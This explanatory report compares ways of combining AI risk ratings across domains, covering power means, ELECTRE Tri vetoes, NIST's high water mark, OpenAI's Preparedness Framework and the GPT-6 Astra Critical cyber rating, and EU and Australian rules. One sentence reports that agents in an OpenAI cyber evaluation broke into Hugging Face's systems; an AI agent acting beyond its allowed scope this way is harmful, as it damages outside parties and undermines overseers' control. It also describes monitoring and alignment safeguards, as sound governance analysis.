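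A third use is comparing systems on an index. For a fixed list of domains, average harm and total harm put systems in the same order, because the average is the total divided by the number of domains. The trouble comes from averaging ratings that don't rise in proportion to harm.

### Between the average and the maximum

Designers who distrust both extremes can use a power mean. They raise each rating to a power p, average the results, and take the p-th root:

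Mₚ = [(r₁ᵖ + r₂ᵖ + … + r₆ᵖ) / 6]^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p grows, the high ratings count for more, and the result approaches the maximum. In the running example with p = 2, the squared ratings add up to 25 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 36. Their average is 6, and the square root of that average is 2.45.

| Power p | Power mean of the running example |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.45 |
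| 4 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 4.18 |
| Very large | close to 5 |

With the cut-offs of 2.5 and 3.5 used earlier, the example model is low-risk at p = 1 or 2, medium-risk at 3 or 4, and high-risk from 5 upwards. The model rated 3 in every domain scores 3.0 at every p, so the example model overtakes it at about p = 3.3. A designer can therefore use p to set how far the other five domains dilute a rating of 5, rather than choosing only between full dilution and none.

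But p is hard to interpret. Setting p = 4 treats harm as if it grew with the fourth power of the rating, so the step from 1 to 2 multiplies harm by 16 while the step from 4 to 5 multiplies it by only 2.4. That would be an odd way to design a scale. Adding low-rated domains also still lowers the score, though by less than it lowers the ordinary average. With two more domains rated 1, the power mean drops from 3.24 to 3.02 at p = 4 and from 4.18 to 4.06 at p = 10.

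A more transparent method is to directly choose the factor by which each level is worse than the one below, average the harms, and convert the result back to the rating scale. Other people can then understand and dispute the designer's choice of factor. For the running example, this method gives 4.22 on the tenfold scale and 2.94 on the doubling scale. Abhishek and colleagues' formula for combining three AI judges has the same form.

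### When adding is legitimate

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions for adding in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard text on choices that involve several goals. An additive value function has the form

V = v₁(r₁) + v₂(r₂) + … + v₆(r₆),

where each v turns a rating in one domain into a value, such as an amount of harm. With three or more domains, and some technical assumptions, such a function can represent people's preferences if the domains are mutually preferentially independent. This means that the trade-offs people accept within any group of domains do not depend on the levels in the other domains.

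A panel can test whether an additive function fits its members' views by asking them about the same trade-off at two different cyber ratings. Suppose that when the model's cyber rating is 1, the members would accept a rise in the privacy rating from 1 to 2 in return for a fall in the discrimination rating from 3 to 2. The panel then asks whether they would still accept it if the cyber rating were 5. They might refuse if the leaked data could include passwords, which are much more dangerous when the model also helps hackers. In that case the trade-off between privacy and discrimination depends on the cyber rating, so no additive function fits the members' views.

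Even if the condition is met, it doesn't justify adding the raw ratings. Keeney and Raiffa's result lets the functions v₁ to v₆ have any shape, so it is as compatible with a scale on which each step is a tenfold increase as with the equal steps that a weighted average assumes.

When outcomes are uncertain, Keeney and Raiffa allow adding only under a stronger condition, additive independence. For example, one model might carry a 50% chance of both a severe cyber attack and a severe epidemic, and a 50% chance of neither. Another might be certain to lead to exactly one of the two, with each equally likely. Each disaster has a 50% chance in both cases, so a sum treats the models as equal. But many people would prefer the second, because hospitals might not be able to cope with an epidemic during a cyber attack. That preference violates additive independence, so representing it requires a formula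 that allows for interactions.

*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) borrows a classification of interactions between risk factors from climate change research. It distinguishes factors that arise independently and jointly affect the overall risk, factors that have a particular effect when combined, and factors that trigger one another. In an example of the third kind, an AI system that threatens access to education could go on to damage equality and then democratic legitimacy. A simple sum is a reasonable approximation only for the first kind.

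Interactions can make a sum too high as well as too low. If a hacker uses the model to steal patients' records, assessors might count the theft under cyber misuse and again under privacy. They can avoid this by agreeing beforehand which domain each harm belongs to. Harms that are worse in combination are harder to handle, because neither the sum nor the highest rating includes the extra harm unless someone rates the combination separately.

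### Rights without an exchange rate

All these calculations assume that harms to different people and of different kinds can be converted into one unit. Many human rights lawyers reject this assumption, and their objection would apply even if the assessors knew every probability and consequence.

The AI Act will require certain organisations that use high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, argues that assessors should consider each right independently, and that a smaller impact on one right cannot compensate for a larger impact on another. For example, if a credit-scoring system protects applicants' data well but unfairly rejects members of one ethnic group, the data protection does not make those rejections any less harmful.

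Mantelero therefore criticises the cumulative score in Canada's assessment and opposes giving rights numerical values, but he doesn't object to rating impacts by level. In an interview with APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, he discusses an assessment model with a four-level matrix for impacts on rights. Assessors can say that a system has a very high impact on equality and a low impact on privacy, but they shouldn't combine the two into a medium impact on rights in general.

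Kaminski raises the related concern that risk analysis usually looks at the population as a whole, so even immense harm to an individual may seem acceptable if the collective benefits are large enough. Imagine that a system saves a million people one minute each but sends one innocent person to prison for a year. It saves about 16,700 hours and takes 8,760 from the prisoner, so it saves time overall. Hours are a good common unit here, but most people would still object because they think a small convenience for a million people cannot make up for a grave wrong to one person.

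Someone could accept one of these objections without the other. Mantelero's concerns different rights, which may have no common unit. In the prison example, the losses and gains fall on different people, and we may not be entitled to offset them even when we can measure them. This second objection also applies within a single domain. If a hiring system discriminates severely against a small group and slightly favours everyone else, an average over all applicants will look harmless.

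Converting harms into numbers can also favour the harms that are easy to count. Kaminski notes that assessors can estimate the cost of identity theft more easily than that of a loss of dignity or autonomy. If they leave out what they can't measure, they in effect count it as zero. She cites America's nuclear regulator, which declined to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk. An ordinal rating at least lets assessors record that a harm is severe without estimating its cost.

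The argument from rights is a strong objection to averages and sums, but it gives only qualified support to the highest-rating rule. That rule also compares different rights, since it assumes that a 4 for privacy is worse than a 3 for discrimination. If rights have no common scale, it would be safer to set a separate limit for each right and act whenever a system exceeds one. The highest-rating rule can do the same if the levels describe the response a harm calls for, so that 5 means "do not release without special approval" in every domain. Assessors then only have to decide whether a severe privacy harm and a severe cyber attack each need special approval, not whether one is as bad as the other.

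Refusing to add harms also makes it hard to account for harms that accumulate. A benefits system might moderately harm the same claimant's privacy, equality and access to support. If assessors consider each right separately, they find three moderate impacts and no severe one, though the claimant experiences all three. Someone who objects to trade-offs between different people can still consider these harms together, because they fall on one person and can make each other worse.

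### Weighing rights against benefits

The reply is that public bodies and companies can't avoid trade-offs. They have limited money and staff, and a measure that protects one right may harm another. To check a hiring system for racial discrimination, for example, a company may need to collect data on applicants' ethnicity, which creates a privacy risk. Even if the company refuses to compare the two risks, it still has to decide whether to collect the data.

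Limited budgets force similar choices, but the answer is sometimes obvious. On the tenfold scale, lowering the cyber rating in the running example from 5 to 4 removes 9,000 units of harm, while lowering both 2s to 1 removes only 18. On the doubling scale, the reductions are 8 and 2 units. On either scale, someone who can afford only one of these projects should choose the cyber one, unless it costs far more.

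Novelli and colleagues point out that a ban can sacrifice the benefits of a system, slow innovation and leave people with a replacement that carries other risks. They also criticise drafts of the AI Act for using lists of uses to fix the balance between competing values in advance, which may make the rules too strict or too lax for a particular system. AEI, an American think tank, has published a similar criticism that the Act forbids some uses, such as inferring people's emotions at work, regardless of what an assessment of the trade-offs would show.

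But the Act is less absolute than this suggests. Mantelero's *The AI Act* (2025) describes it as a compromise between protecting fundamental rights and securing AI's expected benefits. Novelli and colleagues note that it restricts remote biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition, but allows police limited use in exceptional circumstances like terrorist attacks. The legislators evidently thought some benefits could outweigh even a serious interference with privacy.

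European courts already use proportionality review to decide whether the state may restrict a right for the sake of another aim. Novelli and colleagues take their three-step version from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. First, the measure must advance a legitimate aim. Second, it must interfere with the right no more than any equally effective alternative would. Third, the aim must be important enough to justify the remaining interference.

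To apply the third step to AI, they simplify Alexy's weight formula:

W = (I × Wₓ) / (C × Wᵧ).

Suppose the police want a system that sorts people by physical characteristics. I is how much a risk category's restrictions would interfere with public safety, the value the system serves. C is how important it is to protect privacy in this case, and Wₓ and Wᵧ are the weights of public safety and privacy in the abstract. Novelli and colleagues score I as 1 for the minimal-risk category, 2 for limited, 4 for high and 16 for unacceptable, which means a ban. They score C as 1 for light, 2 for moderate, 4 for severe and 16 for major. A result between 1 and 4 means the category is proportionate. A higher result suggests the restrictions are too strict, and a lower one suggests they are too lax.

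If public safety and privacy have equal abstract weights, the formula gives these results:

| Importance of protecting privacy | Minimal | Limited | High | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Severe | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Major | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 1 |

When the importance of privacy is major, only a ban is proportionate, so weighing gives the same result as an override. In the other rows, the formula leaves a choice. At "severe", for example, both the high-risk duties and a ban fall within the range.

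The abstract weights can reverse these results. If public safety had a weight of 16 and privacy a weight of 1, the row for major importance would become identical to the row for light, and the authority could put the system in the minimal-risk category. Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can fix compulsory numerical values for rights in advance, and that attempts to rank the fundamental rights of the European Union have failed. They suggest that the European Commission could set the weights in its rules for applying the Act. They also acknowledge that their model assumes a common measure, but cite the economist Amartya Sen's view that people can make reasoned choices without one. They allow assessors to compare the quantities without numbers.

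Mantelero doesn't reject balancing either, but he wants it to be a separate step after each right has been assessed. Anyone who accepts a severe impact on privacy for the sake of public safety then has to do so openly. In a composite score, the same decision may be hidden in the weights.

Proportionality review shows that institutions can weigh rights without treating them as worthless, but it gives much less support to averaging the domains of a risk assessment. A court asks whether the benefits of a measure justify its interference with a right, and whether a gentler measure would work. A developer could similarly argue that the model in the running example should be available because it helps defenders repair their systems. But the model's score of 1 for biological misuse is not a benefit of this kind, so it would not help justify the risk of cyber attacks.

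## Rules that let one serious rating decide the category

An organisation can stop low ratings from offsetting a 5 for cyber misuse in four main ways.

| Rule | Input | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-rating rule | All the domain ratings | Take the worst one | A category |
| Weighted majority with a veto | The ratings, a weight for each domain and a limit on how bad any one may be | Check that enough domains meet a standard and that none misses it by too much | Admission to a category, or refusal |
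| Listed fact | A yes-or-no fact about the system | Check whether it is true | A fixed category |
| Escalation trigger | The ratings, or doubt about one of them | Check whether any reaches a set level | A fuller review, with the category still open |

In the running example, the highest-rating rule puts the model in the top category at once. An escalation trigger set at 3 sends it to reviewers, who may still decide that it belongs in a lower category. If a listed fact applies, such as the model being able to break into well-defended systems without human help, nobody needs to look at the other ratings.

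A category has no effect until somebody attaches a consequence to it. Two organisations could put the same model in their top category, and one might forbid its release while the other asks the developer to fill in a longer form.

### Majorities with a veto: the ELECTRE methods

Bernard Roy published the first ELECTRE method in 1968 to compare options on several criteria without combining the criteria into one number. A later version, ELECTRE Tri, is the closest to risk categorisation because it sorts options into ordered categories. The designers describe a borderline case for each category, called its profile, and assessors ask whether the system is at least as good as that profile.

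Suppose the low-risk profile has a rating of 2 in every domain and the medium-risk profile has a 3 in every domain. A model is compared with each profile in two parts, and it is high-risk if it fails both comparisons.

The first part measures concordance, the total weight of the domains in which the model is at least as good as the profile. With equal weights, each of the six domains counts for 1/6 of the total. The example model is rated 2 or lower in five domains, so its concordance with the low-risk profile is 5/6, or 83%. If the designers require 75%, the model meets the majority threshold.

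The second part measures discordance, which is how far the model falls short in the remaining domains. Its cyber rating of 5 is three levels worse than the low-risk profile's 2. If the veto threshold is three levels, this rating keeps the model out of the low-risk category despite the majority. The assessors then try the medium profile. The cyber rating is only two levels worse than that profile's 3, so there is no veto, and the model is medium-risk.

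The weights here work as votes. A privacy rating of 1 counts no more than a 2, because either gives the low-risk category privacy's full vote. An excellent rating in one domain therefore can't make up for a terrible one in another, as it can in a weighted average. The majority test also catches problems spread over several domains. A model rated 3 in two domains and 1 in the rest has only 67% concordance with the low-risk profile, so it can't be low-risk.

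The veto threshold is easy to set badly. The next table varies the example's cyber misuse rating and keeps the other five fixed. Under the highest-rating rule, 3 counts as medium and 4 or 5 as high.

| Cyber rating | Highest-rating rule | Veto at three levels | Veto at two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Medium | Low | Low |
| 4 | High | Low | Medium |
| 5 | High | Medium | High |

With a veto at three levels, a model rated 4 for cyber misuse is categorised as low-risk, because five of its six ratings support that category and the 4 falls just short of the veto. Designers would probably miss this unless they tested such cases before adopting the numbers. Counting levels also treats the steps of an ordinal scale as equal. Designers can avoid this by specifying which rating triggers the veto, such as a rule that a cyber rating of 5 excludes a model from both the low and medium categories.

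ELECTRE Tri also has a gradual form of veto. Discordance in a domain rises from 0 to 1 as the shortfall grows. When the discordance d is greater than the concordance C, assessors multiply C by

(1 − d) / (1 − C).

With a concordance of 0.8 and a discordance of 0.9 in one domain, the result is 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.4, below a required 0.75. A discordance of 1 reduces the result to zero, and a discordance below 0.8 has no effect. This makes the change at the threshold less abrupt, but a developer whose model has failed will find the reason harder to follow than "your cyber rating was 5".

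### The high water mark in American federal computing

The highest-rating rule has long been used in computer security. In 2004 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published FIPS 199, a standard that federal agencies use to categorise their information systems. An agency separately rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity (the information being correct and unaltered) and availability. Each rating is low (a limited adverse effect), moderate (a serious one) or high (a severe or catastrophic one).

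Most systems hold several types of information, so the agency takes the worst rating for each of the three objectives. NIST calls this the high water mark. In one of the standard's examples, a power plant's control system holds sensor data and routine administrative records. For the sensor data, confidentiality doesn't matter, but integrity and availability are high. The administrative records are low on all three. The system is therefore low for confidentiality and high for the other two. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate because they think the low rating understates the damage a security breach could do.

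A companion standard from 2006, FIPS 200, takes a second maximum across the three objectives. One high rating makes the whole system high-impact, and one moderate rating with nothing higher makes it moderate-impact. The agency must then apply safeguards, starting from the baseline for that category. NIST's current catalogue has roughly 150 controls and enhancements in the low baseline, 290 in the moderate one and 370 in the high one. A senior official decides separately whether the agency may run the system, and even a high rating does not forbid it.

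The worst rating can stand in for total harm when each level is many times worse than the one below, but NIST gives another reason for using it. The three objectives depend on each other, so a failure in one usually spreads to the others. For example, an intruder who can alter a system's records can often also read them or lock everyone else out. This argument applies to some AI domains better than others. A model that is very good at breaking into computers may also be harder to contain, so its cyber rating is some evidence about loss of control, but much weaker evidence about whether the model treats job applicants fairly.

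The American government doesn't use the second maximum for national security systems. Agencies keep the three ratings separate and choose controls for each objective. A system that must never go down but holds no secrets then gets strong protection against failure without the full set of secrecy measures. This approach takes more work, and managers have no single label to remember.

### Medical trials with one serious flaw

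Cochrane, an organisation that produces reviews of medical evidence, uses a similar rule to judge whether the result of a randomised trial is trustworthy. Jonathan Sterne and colleagues described the current tool, RoB 2, in 2019. It covers five sources of bias: the randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, the way the researchers measured the outcome, and selective reporting. Reviewers answer questions about each source, and an algorithm proposes a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk", which the reviewers can change if they have a reason.

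The overall judgement is low risk only if all five domains are low risk. One domain with some concerns raises it to "some concerns", and one at high risk raises it to high. Averaging the domains would make little sense, because faultless randomisation would not fix pain measurements taken by people who knew which patients had received the drug.

Unlike FIPS 199, RoB 2 also lets reviewers rate a result as high-risk overall if several domains raise some concerns and together substantially lower their confidence in it. This addresses the main gap in a highest-rating rule, which does not account for moderate problems that accumulate. Under the same provision, a panel could put a model rated 3 in all six domains into the high category. But RoB 2 does not specify how many concerns are enough, so two careful teams may treat the same trial differently. Reviewers can use the provision to raise the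 overall judgement, but not to lower it below the worst domain.

RoB 2 lets reviewers decide how to handle a trial judged to be at high risk of bias. They might keep it in the review but leave it out of their main analysis, check whether their conclusion changes without it, or report less certainty.

### OpenAI's highest-category rule

Among AI developers, OpenAI has the best-documented example of a highest-rating rule. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered catastrophic risks in four domains: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, including a model's ability to copy itself, gain resources and improve itself. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in every domain, and planned to do so both before and after mitigations such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

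OpenAI could not deploy a model if any domain was still rated high or critical after mitigation, and could not develop it further if any domain was still rated critical. A high rating before mitigation also required better security against theft of the model. OpenAI's reason for acting on any one domain was that a model's abilities don't necessarily improve at the same rate, so waiting for all of them to rise could mean acting too late.

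The framework describes a hypothetical case in which a newly trained model is rated high for persuasion. OpenAI holds back deployment until mitigations have reduced the rating to medium, and it tightens security against groups that might want to steal the model, probably including foreign disinformation groups. The model's ratings in the other three domains don't affect either decision.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) shows the rule applied to a real model. GPT-4o was rated low in three domains and borderline medium in persuasion, so its overall rating was medium. Averaging the four ratings, with low as 1 and medium as 2, would have given 1.25, which rounds to low.

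The persuasion rating depended on a narrow result. OpenAI tested how far GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. The AI material was not more persuasive in aggregate, but it did better than the human material in three of twelve comparisons, which took it just over a threshold that OpenAI had registered in advance. The voice version was rated low. The worst rating therefore decided the result at two levels, with text setting the rating for persuasion and persuasion setting the overall rating across the four domains.

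The override set GPT-4o's category but did not affect its release, because the framework allowed the company to deploy a medium-risk model. It would have had a practical effect only if the category had been one level higher.

### From one overall score to separate thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, has no overall score. It tracks three domains and defines two thresholds in each, High and Critical. Each threshold has its own list of consequences:

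| Domain | At High | At Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | The same |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same |

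A misaligned model is one that acts against its developer's intentions.

Because each threshold has its own consequences, OpenAI doesn't have to decide whether High for cybersecurity is as serious as High for biology. In the running example, the cyber rating of 5 would require protections against hackers, but the model's biological abilities would need no new safeguards.

Separate thresholds can also account for interactions. OpenAI keeps a second list of abilities that it studies but doesn't yet track in the same way, including the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI plans to respond to this ability with a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked domain. A maximum could not produce that result, because it keeps only the worst level, not the reason for it.

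The new version also dropped persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that the framework now covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion doesn't meet the framework's criteria. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for users and models and its investigations of misuse.

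The one domain that raised GPT-4o above low in 2024 could not have affected its classification a year later. A rule that lets any domain decide the category applies only to the domains it lists. Neither the 2023 version nor the 2025 version listed discrimination or privacy, so a rating of 5 for either would not have changed the classification.

OpenAI also removed the low and medium levels, because it hadn't used them in its operations. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that these levels could be called non-functional but argues that they helped people think about what different models could do. This argument has some merit. Outsiders could tell from "borderline medium" that GPT-4o was close to the next level down, whereas "below High" covers everything from a harmless model to one that will cross the threshold in a month.

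OpenAI sets in advance the levels of test performance that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, but it doesn't apply the thresholds automatically. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers all the evidence before it decides, and can escalate by asking for deeper testing.

A good rating in another domain can't offset a High rating for cybersecurity, but OpenAI may reduce the safeguards that a threshold requires if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the other developer.

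### What the Critical rating did to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first used the Critical threshold on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Without waiting for a firm rating, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model's actions wherever it was working as an agent, including in training. In the running example, this would be like restricting the model as soon as three of the five assessors had rated cyber misuse at 5, before the panel met to agree on a rating.

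OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the firm rating on 1 September. Experts had tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, one of which escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

Whether such evidence is enough for a Critical rating depends on the wording of the threshold, which changed in 2025. In 2023, one route to Critical was the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Since 2025, that route has required this ability only in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A model could meet the newer condition without meeting the older one, so the strictness of an override depends on how the rating that triggers it is defined. The other route, planning and carrying out a novel attack from only a high-level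 goal, is the same in both versions.

OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened the safeguards and then judged that they sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The released model refuses more harmful requests, and a monitor can stop a suspicious task. A small group of testers got the most advanced cyber capabilities first.

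According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the rating also meant that the framework required safeguards even for internal deployment. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model, limited access to them and ran alignment tests that could block Astra's internal use. Workloads that didn't comply stayed on hold until they did.

The Critical rating therefore required safeguards and slowed the release without preventing it. The requirement to "halt further development" lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards it judges adequate. The 2023 version also allowed release after mitigation, but only if the remaining risk was medium or lower. Outsiders could compare OpenAI's rating of the remaining risk with a published definition of medium. They have less to check under the present test, which is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

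The rating was probably not the only cause of the slowdown, and OpenAI might well have paused training without any rating. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks. *Path to Astra* links this pause to the break-in, whereas OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, cites both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra.

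### The rewrite OpenAI announced

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework again before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was close to that level, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the work was in progress. Two weeks later, the company rated Astra under the 2025 wording.

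The rewrite does not appear to have been published by mid-November 2026, but OpenAI had changed its practice in the meantime. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The company also wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

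A review at every stage can stop a model that has crossed no new threshold. This is broader than the 2025 rules, under which a model's capability level determines what OpenAI must do. But until OpenAI publishes revised thresholds, outsiders can't tell which findings would stop a model at each stage.

### Profiling under the EU AI Act

A listed fact can decide a category without any rating. One example is the exception to an exemption in Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act.

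The starting point is Annex III of the Act, a list of uses in areas such as employment, education, border control and access to essential services. A system intended for one of these uses is normally high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers systems that meet at least one of four conditions:

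- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a finished letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A school might use such a system to check whether a teacher's marks have drifted.
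- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise be exempt. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health, finances or behaviour.

An employer might use two tools to process CVs. The first turns them into a table with the same columns for every applicant, which is probably a narrow procedural task. The second predicts how reliable each applicant would be. Because it profiles people, it is high-risk however small its effect on the decision, even if a manager only glances at its predictions after drawing up a shortlist.

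The provider first decides whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasons before putting the system on the market and show them to the authorities on request. The authorities can reclassify the system if they think the provider got it wrong. They can check for profiling more easily than for "significant risk", though people can still disagree about whether a tool evaluates an applicant or only describes one.

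The amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for Annex III uses to December 2027 but kept the four conditions and the profiling exception. The exception determines a system's category, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and a conformity assessment before sale. The exception doesn't ban the system or trigger a special review.

### Accepting each systemic risk in the EU Code of Practice

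Article 6(3) doesn't help with the running example, because the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act classes the most capable of these as models with systemic risk, and their providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks.

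For each risk, the company defines in advance what it will accept, usually with tiers based on what a model can do. It then compares the model with these criteria and leaves a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the possibility that its tests have underestimated the model. The company has to find each identified risk acceptable, and it also has to find the overall systemic risk acceptable. In symbols, with A for acceptable:

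Proceed only if A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ and A(overall).

The condition on individual risks is non-compensatory, so if the company has decided that a cyber rating of 5 is unacceptable, a model with that rating fails whatever its other ratings are. The condition on overall risk covers cases where each risk is barely tolerable but the combination is not. Meeting it doesn't excuse a bad result in one domain, because the company must meet every condition.

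If the condition fails, the company has to bring the risks down to an acceptable level before it continues. It may need to add safeguards, restrict access, hold back the release or withdraw a model already on the market, and then assess the risks again. Of the AI rules described here, this one has the widest reach, because a single unacceptable risk can stop development, release and use. However, the company writes its own acceptance criteria, and a generous definition of "acceptable" could make the strict rule ineffective. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, therefore has to examine the criteria as well as the results.

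The code at least limits a company's freedom to choose the domains. A signatory can't leave out harmful manipulation because its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. In a document on how its practices fit the code and Californian law, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. That framework tracks three domains and the code names four risks, so OpenAI has to cover manipulation outside the framework.

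### Ratings that start or deepen a review

Other public bodies use a single worrying rating to decide how closely to examine a use of AI. The AI impact assessment tool from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency begins with a short assessment of an agency's proposal. Officials rate the risk of several kinds of harm, including unfair discrimination and privacy or security problems, as low, medium or high, based on the likelihood and consequences of each.

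If every rating is low and the responsible official agrees, the agency can skip the full assessment. One medium rating is enough to require the full assessment, which covers matters such as fairness, reliability, transparency and people's ability to contest a decision. A high rating also calls for closer oversight by senior officials. Neither a medium nor a high rating blocks the project, and the full assessment may find that the agency can manage the risk.

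In Canada's procedure, by contrast, a project with one alarming answer can still end up at Level I and avoid peer review. But the Australian trigger depends on officials completing the short assessment honestly. If an official rates a medium risk as low, the project avoids the full assessment and the people who might have noticed the mistake.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, also uses the highest rating to set the depth of scrutiny. It proposed its framework on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to the Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU. A project team first lists the ways its system could harm people's rights. It scores each harm for gravity, number of people affected and likelihood, then adds the scores to get that harm's risk level. The highest levels guide how thoroughly the team should manage the risks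 and how closely to involve the people affected.

Suppose a system for allocating social housing has a very high risk of discrimination and low risks for everything else. The team should still plan for very high risk and consult extensively. The very high rating determines how much work the team has to do before anyone can reasonably decide whether the system may go ahead.

However, the maximum is taken only across harms. The score for each harm is still a sum, so a grave harm that is unlikely and would affect few people can get the same total as a milder one that is likely and would affect many. If a housing system could, in rare cases, leave a disabled tenant without a home, the low scores for likelihood and number of people affected would partly offset the score for gravity. A less serious harm might then have the highest level on the team's list, and the maximum would select that harm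 instead.

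## False alarms and other costs of letting one rating decide

An override sets the category from a single rating, so a mistake in that rating becomes a mistake in the category. Averaging would dilute the mistake, just as it dilutes a real concern.

Suppose assessors have a 5% chance of wrongly giving an acceptable model a severe rating in any one domain. The model has a 95% chance of avoiding this in one domain and a 0.95⁶ = 74% chance of avoiding it in all six. The other 26% of the time, the highest-rating rule produces a false alarm. With n domains and a chance p of a mistake in each,

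false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With ten domains, the rate is 40%. Adding domains can raise the highest rating but never lower it, so a developer who wants a low category would ask for a short list under an override, whereas a long list helps under an average.

The formula assumes that mistakes in different domains are independent. If they always occurred together, for example because one faulty test environment caused them all, only 5% of acceptable models would trigger a false alarm. The rate for six domains can't exceed 30%, the sum of the six separate chances, no matter how the mistakes are related. So 26% is close to the worst case for this error rate.

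### How many assessors should it take?

The false-alarm rate rises to 79% if any of the five assessors can trigger the override in any of the six domains, because that gives 30 chances for a mistake. An organisation can lower the rate by requiring two or three assessors to give a severe rating in the same domain, but it will then miss more real risks.

| Severe ratings needed in one domain | False alarms across six domains | Real severe risks detected |
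|---|---|---|
| One of five | 79% | 92% |
| Two of five | 13% | 66% |
| Three of five | 0.7% | 32% |

For the middle row, the chance that at least two of five assessors make the same mistake in one domain is 1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or 2.3%. The chance that this happens in at least one of six domains is 13%. The last column assumes that each assessor has a 40% chance of spotting a real severe risk, and counts only severe ratings in the domain where the risk lies.

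Requiring a majority almost eliminates false alarms but misses two-thirds of the real risks. It misses so many because each assessor is more likely to overlook a real risk than to spot it. If each had an 80% chance of spotting one, a majority would detect 94% of real risks. A majority rule therefore suits obvious dangers much better than ones that only a specialist would recognise. In the running example, three of the five assessors rated cyber misuse at 5 before they met, so the model would trigger the override under any of these rules.

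The table also assumes that the assessors make mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same test report, they are in effect one assessor, and every rule gives 26% false alarms and 40% detection. Suppose instead that in each domain there is a one-in-five chance that all five copy their answer from one report, and that they otherwise judge independently. The false-alarm rate for three of five then rises from 0.7% to 6.4%, while the rate for one of five falls from 79% to 72%. For agreement to be informative, an organisation has to give its assessors different evidence, or at least have them rate the model before they discuss it.

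### When a false alarm is worth its cost

A false alarm can delay a useful product, keep a model from people who would use it to repair software, or take reviewers away from a more dangerous system. A miss can cost far more. Let q be the probability that the model has a severe risk. If the organisation doesn't escalate, its expected loss is q × C_miss. If it does, it wastes C_false with probability 1 − q. Escalation has the lower expected cost when

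q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. An organisation that escalates models with a probability just above 1% should expect about 99 false alarms for every real risk it finds among them. A high false-alarm rate therefore doesn't prove that a trigger is badly set. (The rule assumes that the review finds every real risk. If it finds only half, the threshold roughly doubles.)

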